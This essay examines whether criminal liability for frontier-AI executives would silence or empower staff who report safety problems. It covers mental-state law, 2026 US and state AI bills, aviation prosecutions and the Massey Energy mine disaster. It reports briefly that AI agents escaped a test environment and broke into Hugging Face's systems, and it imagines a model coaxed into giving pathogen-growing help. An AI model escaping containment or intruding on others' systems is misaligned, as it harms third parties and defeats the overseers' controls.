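# Personal criminal exposure and candid internal reporting at AI developers

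## What criminal exposure means, and who at an AI company would face it

Criminal exposure is the chance that a particular person will face investigation, charges or prison for something that happened at the company where they work. Executives in the food, drug, car and banking industries have faced it for decades. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed extending it to frontier developers, the companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model above a legal computing threshold, usually 10^26 operations. Supporters hope the threat of prison will make executives more careful. Some critics worry that staff may stop passing bad news upward once it can help convict the boss who receives it. Others expect that a boss who can go to prison for ignoring a warning will find it harder to ignore one. A third view is that either can happen, depending on whom the law threatens and whose reports it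 protects.

No executive has gone to prison over an unsafe AI model, so most of the evidence on this disagreement comes from other industries. The legal side is easier to apply to AI directly, as in the following hypothetical case. A safety researcher at a frontier developer is running the last tests on a model that ships in a week. She finds that, after some coaxing, the model gives step-by-step help with growing a dangerous pathogen, which the company's published safety policy rules out. The vice-president who approves releases does not know this. If she emails him her results, he can delay the launch or go ahead, but if he goes ahead, there will be a dated record that she told him.

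Whether that email could lead to his conviction depends on the state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove, which differs from one crime to another.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

American lawyers usually classify guilty states of mind using the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have borrowed from. The most serious is purpose, which means the accused wanted the harm. Hardly anyone expects to prove that an AI executive wanted the harm, and a staff warning would add little to the proof.

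A person acts knowingly when they are aware that a fact is true or practically certain that a result will follow. How much the researcher's email would prove therefore depends heavily on which fact or result the offence names. If the crime were releasing a model known to fail a required safety test, the email would come close to proving the case by itself. If the crime were knowingly causing deaths, it would prove much less, because a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon does not make anyone practically certain that someone will.

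A warning makes the most difference for recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Before the vice-president reads the email, he has at worst failed to notice a danger. Once he has read it, he is aware of the danger, and shipping the model unchanged starts to look like conscious disregard. He could still have a defense if he passed the results to a second team that found a flaw in the test, or added a filter that blocked the dangerous outputs. A jury could then decide that the remaining risk was one a reasonable company would take.

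A person can be criminally negligent without being aware of a risk, if he should have seen it and fell far short of ordinary care in missing it. An executive who received no warning can therefore be guilty of a negligence offence. His staff's silence helps him less than it would against a charge that requires awareness, and it may count against him if he designed a release process in which nobody was responsible for raising objections.

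Federal criminal law does not sort mental states this neatly. Its statutes use words such as "willfully", whose meaning depends on the context. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that the word required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the particular licensing rule he broke. The one detailed criminal clause on frontier AI before Congress also uses "willfully".

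An executive who arranges not to know something can still be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The standard modern statement of the doctrine comes from a civil case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court drew on criminal law to hold that the manufacturer could not plead ignorance of SEB's patent. It held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, and it faulted the lower court for accepting "deliberate indifference" in place of active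 efforts to avoid the truth.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat the vice-president as knowing what the biology results contain if he suspects they are bad and tells the team to hold them until after launch. The case is less clear if the researcher only hints ("you should look at the biology numbers before Tuesday") and he never opens the file. The hint supplies the suspicion, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that he left the file unopened deliberately, not because he was busy and inattentive. If she tells him nothing, for her own reasons, and he had no reason to suspect anything, the doctrine does not apply to him.

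For some offences, prosecutors need not prove any guilty state of mind. These are mostly public-welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes covering things like food and medicines. Courts can convict senior officers of them under a line of cases known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned the general manager of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction even though nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) extended the principle to the president of a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. It was enough that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. If an officer offers evidence that he was powerless to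 prevent a violation, the government must prove that he was not.

A warning was not part of the offence in *Park*, but it helped prosecutors defeat the most natural excuse. The Food and Drug Administration had written to Park in 1970 about similar conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. When he testified that he relied on dependable subordinates to keep the warehouses clean, prosecutors used the earlier trouble to show that he had reason to know the system was failing, and the Supreme Court approved. Park was fined $250. Later defendants have received harsher sentences. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak, though the government did not contend that they had known the eggs were contaminated.

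### AI law and AI bills in December 2026

The laws now in force for frontier developers stop short of all this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI statutes, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's, known as SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks these duties, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Nobody goes to prison. In the invented case, releasing the model against the company's own published policy could cost the company money under SB 53, while the vice-president would owe nothing personally. (The same statute protects some employees who report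 dangers.)

If he read the email and then told investors or a federal agency that the model had passed its biology tests, he could be prosecuted under existing federal fraud and false-statement laws, even without an AI statute. Those laws punish knowing lies, but they don't cover the decision to release the model.

The most detailed criminal clause so far is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry. Most of its duties carry only civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Section 8, on emergency orders, adds prison terms. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict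 a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

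The researcher is making her choice a week before launch, when there is no emergency order, so a vice-president who reads her warning and releases the model anyway commits no crime under section 8. Her finding could still lead to an order. The bill would require the largest developers to give licensed outside assessors access to their records, and an assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The vice-president would be at personal risk only after the order arrived, and the warnings that counted against him then would be about breaching the order rather than about the model's dangers. Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. An engineer's note that the new coding assistant had learned from the suspended model's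 outputs could therefore turn an innocent breach into a wilful one.

A proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 would create much broader criminal exposure. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the legislation would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and ban superintelligence outright. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Individuals who attempt to violate or circumvent the pause or the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described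 the legislation as forthcoming and compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The summary does not specify a mental state for the offence. "Attempt" and "circumvent" both suggest deliberate conduct, and the Supreme Court tends to presume a fault requirement where penalties are severe, so if the final text were also silent, courts would most likely require knowledge. Internal testing would then be central to every prosecution, because whether a system falls inside the definition depends on its capabilities, which the company's own evaluators measure. A researcher who wrote "this model now exceeds our staff on most tasks" would be telling her superiors that they might be committing a crime by continuing.

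*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer texts in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, now under Trahan's name without Obernolte's; a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The comparison focuses on who tests the models and how strict the standards are. It does not cover criminal penalties, so it leaves open whether Trahan's revision keeps the ten-year clause. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the press release for SAFE, lists civil penalties and emergency authority and does not mention prison. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release. If a licensing law of that kind made unapproved release a crime, the offence could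 occur at launch without a prior emergency order, and a researcher's warning in the final week before launch would matter much more than it does under the July bill.

### Proposals aimed at the company

Two other proposals would create crimes for companies but not for their officers. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, put one forward on 8 September 2026. According to Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings would be criminally liable when the system takes part in a crime. Penalties would include fines, restitution to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business. This account is secondary, and Uthmeier's office was still working on the proposal with legislators, so the details may change. The proposal builds on Florida's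 accomplice law, which is an awkward fit because accomplices ordinarily have to intend the crime they help with. It would also make companies liable for failing to fix known loopholes. That part is more workable, and it bears directly on candour, since a company usually knows of a loophole from an employee's report.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did that would have committed several crimes. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, argues that no existing offence squarely fits the incident, because corporate guilt in the United States and England depends on some human having a guilty mind. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence modelled on the British crime of failing to prevent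 fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". A trial would examine the company's safeguards, and either side could use internal warnings as evidence. A report followed by a fix would support the company's defence, while a report that nobody acted on could defeat it. The company would also find it hard to present an absence of reports as proof of care. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American precedents for separating the harmful act from the fault, but acknowledges that both cases concerned individual officers.

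| Measure | Who could face a penalty | For what | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The company; civil penalty only | Breaking publication, reporting or safety-framework duties | No crime |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Any person; up to 10 years | Violating a federal emergency order, or directing a violation | Wilful |
| Superintelligence ban, Sanders and Casar | Any person, up to 20 years; also the company | Attempting to break or get around the pause or the ban | Not given in the summary |
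| Florida proposal, in Nair's account | The company | An AI system's part in a crime; leaving known loopholes open | Knowledge, at least for loopholes |
| Slabe's proposed offence | The company | Serious harm by its AI system | None to prove; reasonable precautions are a defence |

### Which people inside the company

The July FRONTIER text would extend criminal exposure beyond executives. Its emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who, with actual notice of the order, acts together with them in the suspended activity. An engineer who kept the model running on an internal server after reading the order could face the same ten years in prison as the chief executive who told her to. So could a safety researcher who kept using the model in her own work, if the order covered internal use.

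An offence built on *Park* would expose people to criminal liability according to their authority. At many companies that would include the chief executive. It might also include a head of safety with the formal power to stop a release, who would be exposed because of that power even though the job exists to make releases safer. None of the AI measures above adopts the doctrine for individual officers, so legislators could still adopt it, but it puts no one at risk at present.

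For knowledge-based offences, by contrast, exposure depends on who has the information. In the invented case the chief executive, two levels up, knows nothing about the pathogen result. If the vice-president reads the email, tells nobody and ships the model, then of the two, only he knew. If he forwards it to the chief executive, both of them knew, and the decision to go ahead is hers as well.

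## The case that the threat of jail silences employees

Some people expect criminal exposure to stop employees from sending emails like the researcher's, because managers who can go to prison for what they know will prefer to know less, and their employees will notice.

Aviation safety organisations have made a version of this argument since at least 2000. In October 2006, four of them issued the Flight Safety Foundation's *Joint Resolution Regarding Criminalization of Aviation Accidents*, which objected to the growing use of safety information in criminal proceedings but did not ask for immunity. *Criminalization* (2007), in the Foundation's magazine AeroSafety World, accepted that prosecution is appropriate "in extreme cases". In an announcement by the Foundation (2010), its president, William Voss, warned that overzealous prosecutors "can have a chilling effect on cooperation with accident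 investigators".

The safety scientist Sidney Dekker goes further in *The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (2010). He writes that the biggest concern about prosecution after an accident is that it interferes with safety investigations and "destroys the willingness of people to voluntarily report errors and violations". He is writing about pilots, air traffic controllers and nurses who err while doing their ordinary work. He sets aside industries such as construction and food processing, where people often want criminal law to reach managers, and notes that the harm to reporting seems better documented in aviation and healthcare. His argument therefore does not cover an executive who overrides a warning. Applying it to AI companies requires explaining how a threat aimed mainly at executives would silence their subordinates.

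### How the threat would reach the person with the warning

The person who knows about a fault often helped to cause it. Marshall Filler, a lawyer for aircraft repair companies, gave an example at a congressional hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000). He had represented companies involved in two crashes, one caused by cargo loading and one by maintenance, that killed 19 people in total. The six to eight people who had loaded or repaired the aircraft all had useful information for investigators. Because they talked, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could warn the rest of the industry almost immediately.

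An AI researcher can be in the same position as those loaders. Suppose she also designed the biology tests for the company's previous model, which is already public, and her new results suggest that those tests missed the same flaw. Her email warning the vice-president about the new model would then also admit that her earlier tests may have failed. If she expects that prosecutors might investigate, she has a reason to recheck her results a few more times before sending it.

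The email would also be hard to keep from prosecutors. The law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that, under American law, neither a company nor its managers can use the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination to withhold corporate records. Prosecutors who suspect wrongdoing can demand the records and use what the company's own checks found. The easiest way for staff to adapt is to stop writing things down. A researcher who raises the problem in a corridor has still warned her boss, but he can more easily misunderstand or forget a spoken warning. This part of the argument applies best to people who share the blame, because a written record mostly protects a researcher who had no part in the fault by proving that she spoke up.

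The vice-president can discourage bad news without forbidding it. He can ask to see only final results, hold the release review without minutes, or show irritation at the one person who brings him a problem in launch week. A prosecutor would struggle to prove wilful blindness from his tone of voice, but employees are good at reading such signals and often have reason to obey them. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled part of this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). When a boss judges a subordinate's work by comparing it with his own impressions, the subordinate gains by guessing those impressions and reporting something close to them. Prendergast's model includes no threat of prison. The silencing argument adds that threat, which gives the boss a legal reason to go on believing that the AI model is safe.

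Lawyers then discourage staff from talking. Filler told the hearing that after a crash the companies involved would now hire criminal lawyers at once and offer their employees lawyers at company expense, and that those lawyers would advise silence. Kenneth Quinn, a former FAA chief counsel, represented SabreTech, the maintenance contractor that prosecutors charged over the 1996 ValuJet crash in Florida. He called it "borderline malpractice" not to tell a client at risk of prosecution about the right to stay silent, and said the client should seriously consider not cooperating.

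The hearing's best evidence that the threat of jail silences employees concerned a 1999 fuel pipeline rupture in Bellingham, Washington, which caused a fire that killed three young men. A criminal investigation began immediately, and more than a year later federal accident investigators had still not been able to interview most of the key people who were running the pipeline at the time. Other testimony was more reassuring. The pilots' union was still advising its members to cooperate fully with crash investigators. Guy Lewis, whose office had prosecuted SabreTech, said it did not charge people for mistakes and had not seen witnesses in its district "clam up", partly because prosecutors could arrange immunity. Lewis had an interest in defending that prosecution, just as Quinn and Filler had an interest in protecting their clients.

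All of this testimony is about talking to outside investigators after people have died. An employee who refuses to speak to the police may still have told her boss everything beforehand. Lawyers would affect reports to management only if they got involved before an accident. A company that feared prosecution might tell its safety staff to take worrying results to the legal department first, since American law often protects requests for legal advice from disclosure. The vice-president might then get a lawyer's careful summary a week late. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how companies behave after accidents.

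Finally, colleagues see in each case what could happen to them, and they may pay more attention to the charge than to the verdict. Prosecutors charged three people along with SabreTech. A jury acquitted two of them, and the third fled before trial. Quinn said that truthful statements to accident investigators had led to the charges and that the defendants' lives "have been ruined as a result". Dekker describes a Swedish nurse whom a court convicted over a medication error. Other people had reported the same kind of error to the regulator more than 300 times that year, and any of them could reasonably wonder why she was the one convicted.

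Dekker's most vivid example is from New Zealand. In 1995 an Ansett airliner crashed near Palmerston North, killing four people. The pilots survived and faced possible manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep the cockpit voice recording from the police, but prosecutors won access to it. Pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights, though they had not crashed and nobody was investigating them. The episode is better evidence that prosecutions change the behavior of people who aren't being prosecuted than that staff will stop talking to their bosses. The pilots were protecting themselves rather than a manager, and they did it by switching off a machine.

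### The price of finding out

Economists of law have a similar worry that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Coffee (2022), a law professor's account of the debate over corporate crime, describes critics who argue that harsh penalties lead companies to monitor their employees less, partly because discovering and reporting a crime becomes more expensive. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) first made this argument, about a company that is liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it tried to stop them, as is roughly the case under American federal law.

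Monitoring changes such a company's expected penalty in two opposite ways. It lowers the penalty because employees who think they will be caught commit fewer crimes, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect. It also raises the penalty because the government is more likely to find out about the crimes that still occur, which they call the liability enhancement effect.

In their example, a firm's employees commit five offences if it does not monitor them, each with a one-in-five chance of detection, and three if it does, each with a one-in-two chance. If the fine is $10 million per detected offence, the firm expects to pay $10 million in fines without monitoring and $15 million with it, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore better off not monitoring, even though society is better off with three offences than with five. Doubling the fine would increase the difference in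 expected fines from $5 million to $10 million, making monitoring even less attractive to the firm.

The result depends on the numbers. In a variant that Arlen and Kraakman also work through, monitoring cuts the offences to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The firm's expected fine then falls from $10 million to about $6.7 million, so it will monitor if monitoring costs less than the $3.3 million difference. The argument therefore shows that a penalty can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing, but not that penalties usually do.

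Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties for corporate crime, with large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly, so that a company that looks for wrongdoing does not pay more for finding it. Arlen (2012) later argues in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that deterring corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for individuals as well as for companies. People who cite Arlen's argument against jailing executives are therefore using it to support a position Arlen does not hold.

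Three things must be true for the argument to carry over from a company to a vice-president. First, learning about a danger must raise his own chance of conviction. It does for offences that require knowledge or recklessness, but much less for an offence like the one in *Park*, where the defendant's authority was enough to convict him. Second, he must be able to influence what he learns. A company can decide not to record its brokers' phone calls, but a vice-president has to rely on test budgets, meeting agendas and the way he treats people. Third, the researcher must go along with him, either because she shares his exposure or because she fears for her job.

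Arlen's company learns of offences that have already happened or will happen anyway, whereas the vice-president learns of the pathogen result before launch, when he can still stay out of trouble by postponing it. He may still prefer not to know. Suppose the flaw is real, and he faces a one-in-1,000 chance of prison if he releases the model in ignorance and a one-in-20 chance if he releases it after reading the email. Delaying the release would cost him his annual bonus. If he would accept the smaller risk to keep the bonus, he is better off if the email never arrives, because once it does he must either give up the bonus or accept a risk fifty times larger.

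Those numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is strong when a boss who knows about the problem faces much more danger than one who doesn't, and when fixing the problem has a downside for him. If releasing the model in ignorance carried a one-in-25 chance of prison, avoiding the email would gain him very little. If there were no criminal exposure at all, he could read the email and launch anyway without personal legal risk, so he would have no legal reason to avoid it. On the same numbers, he might well delay the launch once the email has arrived, and people who want executives to face criminal liability are counting on that.

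### Silence without any threat of prison

People hold back bad news even when they have nothing to fear from passing it on. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed a 1970 experiment to rule out other influences on the messenger, including any obvious reward or punishment. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good.

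Later research found that people are also reluctant to pass bad news to strangers. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, a 1979 paper, describes how experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news in every city except Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 participants and traces the reluctance more to a private fear of upsetting the recipient than to worry about looking bad. If that is right, some employees will soften a warning out of kindness, and they may soften it more when their boss could go to prison over it.

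Employees also have workplace reasons to stay silent. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. Most often the issue was a colleague's or boss's performance, but 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked and 20% about ethics or fairness. The sample is small, and the 85% includes anyone who had held back even once, so the study is weak evidence of how often employees withhold warnings.

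Prosecution does not appear among the reasons the interviewees gave for staying silent. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. Of the 34 who had held back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

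Morrison and Milliken had already named this organisational silence in a 2000 article. They argued that employees learn from one another's stories that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and that this belief can spread from one subject to many. *Sounds of Silence*, NYU Stern's summary of the work, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to speak openly.

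These findings make it harder to blame criminal law for employees' silence. Many employees keep quiet even when nobody is facing prison, so if an AI company's staff kept quiet after Congress passed a criminal statute, that would not show that the statute silenced them. A researcher who already fears being called a troublemaker may not be thinking about prosecutors at all.

The threat of jail could still make employees more silent. Many of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees who could not speak freely about the organisation in general could still raise problems with specific tasks and projects. A failed safety test is that sort of problem, so criminal exposure could stop employees from reporting something they would normally raise. Milliken and colleagues also cite research suggesting that frightened people recall whatever confirms their fear and overestimate the danger. A handful of prosecutions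 could therefore frighten far more people than are ever charged.

The claim is that when a manager's or an employee's criminal exposure rises, employees tell their superiors less than before, or tell them later and in vaguer terms, and that this drop goes beyond what fear of being labeled negatively or losing a job already causes. Research on ordinary silence cannot confirm this additional effect. Dekker himself wrote that the effect of prosecution on incident reporting needed more systematic, quantitative study, and he was writing about aviation and healthcare, where the case is strongest.

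## The case that it gives employees leverage

An executive who would rather not know about a danger usually can't stop an employee from telling him. Once she emails him, he can no longer launch without knowing about it. Going ahead then carries a much higher risk of prison for him, although she has no authority over the launch.

A fine on the company would give her much less leverage, because the vice-president can weigh it against the profit from launching on time. Judge James Wynn described this problem in *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship* (2017), an appeals court ruling about a coal executive. If breaking a safety law earns a company more than the fine it expects to pay, officers who face no personal liability will treat the fine as a "license fee", an expression Wynn took from *Park*. He wrote that Congress threatened mine operators with prison so that they would personally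 bear some of the consequences of breaking the rules.

### From a warning to a decision

The researcher's email gives her leverage only if the vice-president learns from it the facts that the offence depends on. An email that said only "I'm uneasy about Tuesday" would be too vague. At Blankenship's trial, the judge told jurors that a mine supervisor acts wilfully if he knows that someone is not doing what a safety standard requires and deliberately lets that continue. A warning written with such a rule in mind would name the requirement, describe how the company is breaking it and propose a remedy. The researcher would identify the biology test, attach the outputs and cite the part of the safety policy that prohibits them.

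The employee also has to send her warning to someone who can stop the launch, such as a vice-president. Telling a colleague doesn't prove what the vice-president knew, and a note to the legal department may never reach him. A dated email to him is good evidence that he knew, and a reply is better, because without one he could say he never opened the email.

The employee's email does not have to prove that she is right. The judge in the Blankenship case let jurors consider inspectors' safety citations as evidence of what Blankenship knew and intended, but not as proof that the violations had happened. Prosecutors could use a staff email in the same way, to show that the vice-president had been warned, and prove the danger with other evidence. She can therefore write before she is certain, as long as she is honest about how certain she is.

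Finally, she needs a decision while it can still be changed. She can ask the vice-president either to hold the release or to write down, before Tuesday, why the result does not matter. To write a reason he would be willing to defend later, he may have to get another team to repeat the test. If he doesn't answer, she can send the results to the chief executive, who will then know about them too. She doesn't have to mention prison, because the argument assumes only that he thinks prosecution is possible. It can therefore work even if prosecutors never bring a case.

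### Bill Ross's warnings at Massey Energy

The best-documented test of this argument comes from coal mining. Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch mine in Montcoal, West Virginia. In 2009 the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) identified 549 violations there, many involving poor ventilation and accumulations of combustible material. Bill Ross had spent more than three decades at MSHA before joining Massey in 2008 to help it comply with the rules.

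In June 2009 Ross told a board member and a Massey lawyer, Stephanie Ojeda, what he had found, and Ojeda wrote it up in a memo for Blankenship and other executives. According to Claims Journal's *Massey Adviser Says He Warned of Danger Months Before Upper Big Branch* (2015), his concerns included explosive coal dust building up because of poor ventilation. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the Justice Department's later Supreme Court filing by Wall, Wood and colleagues, quotes him as saying that the attitude at many Massey operations was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Ross also thought the mines had too few workers. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported from the trial that foremen had told him they were running "skeleton crews".

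Blankenship had asked for the interview with Ross, and he understood that the memo could hurt him. He recorded his own phone calls, and jurors later heard some of them. Marra, in *Secretly Recorded Calls Subject of Blankenship Trial Tuesday*, reports that Blankenship called Ross's account "worse than a Charleston Gazette article". He also said that if a Massey mine had a fatal accident, it would be "a terrible document to be in discovery", the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over its records.

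Ross was hopeful at first. When the company asked him for solutions that July, he wrote that he was "thrilled about a new Massey Energy Company". Blankenship then invited him to lunch, and Ross thought he was about to lose his job. At the lunch, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Witness*, Ross proposed adding one worker in each of Massey's roughly 50 mine sections. Blankenship asked what that would cost, and Ross said he didn't know, but that the company could not afford a disaster.

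Massey did change some things. In August 2009 it launched a Hazard Elimination Program to halve violations, and Blankenship was receiving daily reports of safety citations. His lawyers point out in their appeal filing, *Brief of Appellant* (Taylor, Smith and Delinsky, 2016), that several prosecution witnesses, including Ross, believed he wanted fewer violations. Prosecutors suggested that the program was for show, and played a call in which Blankenship discussed a press release about it that would give the company a chance to "do some propaganda".

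Massey did the opposite of what Ross wanted on staffing, the issue that mattered most to him. In January 2010 Ross wrote to a company lawyer, "I fear the worst is yet to come." Massey then cut workers at Upper Big Branch, a decision that, according to Wynn, Blankenship would have had to approve. Less than two months later, on 5 April, a coal-dust explosion at the mine killed 29 men.

A grand jury indicted Blankenship in November 2014. In closing arguments, prosecutors called the June 2009 memo the "single most important document in the case". They argued that he had known about the violations and chosen to keep up production and pay the fines. Chris Blanchard, who ran the Massey subsidiary that operated the mine, testified to an understanding that paying fines cost less than preventing every violation, but he denied that he and Blankenship had conspired to break the law. Ross wept on the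 stand over his 2009 recommendations, then agreed under cross-examination that Blankenship had never suggested breaking the law.

The jurors deliberated for ten days and twice reported that they were deadlocked. On 3 December 2015 they convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of securities fraud and making false statements. Judge Irene Berger gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and told him he had been part of a "dangerous conspiracy", according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Ex-coal CEO gets 1 year in prison for deadly mine blast* (2016). The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Blankenship v. United States*, 2017). A later challenge over documents that prosecutors should have given the defence also failed.

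Wynn's opinion makes warnings more useful to prosecutors. Blankenship's lawyers, relying on *Bryan*, the gun-dealing case, argued that "willfully" required proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Wynn held that under the mine safety law the word also covers reckless disregard, which jurors can infer when someone keeps breaking the rules after repeated warnings. (Wall and colleagues argued that a separate instruction had still required the jurors to find that Blankenship knew his conduct was unlawful.) If courts read the same word in the FRONTIER bill as Wynn did, an executive who ignored several warnings that a suspended model was still running would have trouble claiming the breach was an oversight.

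The warnings clearly helped to convict Blankenship, but how much they changed what he did beforehand is much less clear. They led to requests for advice and may have contributed to a safety campaign, but they did not lead to the extra miners, and 29 people died. Blankenship saw that the memo was legally dangerous, but his recorded worry was about a lawsuit, and he tried to keep the memo confidential.

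This is a weak test of the leverage argument for two reasons. First, the threat was small, since a first offence carried at most a year in prison and prosecutors rarely charge chief executives over safety. Portside reported that David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, predicted after the trial that few cases would involve a senior executive so closely involved in daily operations. Second, successful warnings are hard to find. If Massey had hired the miners and the mine had not exploded, there would have been no trial and nobody outside the company would have read the memo.

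### The Hide No Harm bill

Some senators wanted a heavier penalty and a clear duty to act on a warning. In July 2014 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Hide No Harm bill, which would have made it a crime for responsible officers to knowingly conceal serious dangers. He introduced it after General Motors recalled cars with a defective ignition switch. Consumer Federation of America's *New Legislation Would Allow Criminal Penalties Against Corporate Officers Who Hide Information* (2014) linked the switch to at least 13 deaths.

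The U.S. Senate's *Hide No Harm Act of 2022* would require an officer to tell a federal agency about a serious danger within 24 hours of acquiring "actual knowledge" of it, and to report it in writing within 15 days. The officer would also have to warn affected employees in writing and, where possible, anyone else at risk. Knowingly failing to do so could bring up to five years in prison, and the company could not pay the officer's fine. The duty would apply to officers whose position gave them the authority to find out about a danger and the responsibility to communicate it.

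Under such a law, an employee's warning would make a later conviction easier, and it could also start a 24-hour deadline on the day it arrived. Missing the deadline would be a crime even if nobody was ever hurt, so an officer who wanted to ignore the warning would have to decide almost at once to risk prison. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote in *Hide No Harm Act of 2015 Targets Employers, Directors and Officers*, its note on the previous version, that the bill would "severely ratchet up the stakes" for senior executives.

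However, the researcher might get little help from it. The text defined a serious danger as a hidden and imminent risk of death or serious injury from the normal or reasonably foreseeable use of a product. A lawyer could argue that using a chatbot to grow a pathogen is not normal use, and that the risk is not imminent before the chatbot's release. The protection against retaliation also covered only people who told a federal agency, warned employees or informed others "as required under this section". An employee who only emailed her boss was not clearly protected, even though her email gave him the knowledge that started the deadline.

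The bill also strengthened the opposing argument. An officer had a duty to report only if he had actual knowledge, so he would have even more reason to discourage the email than the vice-president has now.

Congress never voted on it. The 2015 version died in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB2140* (2015). Blumenthal and Senator Bob Casey introduced the 2022 version on 29 November, with a companion bill in the House. The 2022 version lapsed when that Congress ended five weeks later. There is therefore no record of how executives or their staff would behave under it.

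### Keeping the warning out of sight

Executives can respond to the threat by moving safety discussions into communications that prosecutors cannot obtain. Massey tried this. A lawyer wrote the June 2009 memo, Blankenship said on tape that he had meant to keep it "privileged and confidential", and someone, presumably Ojeda, marked Ross's July recommendations as covered by attorney-client privilege.

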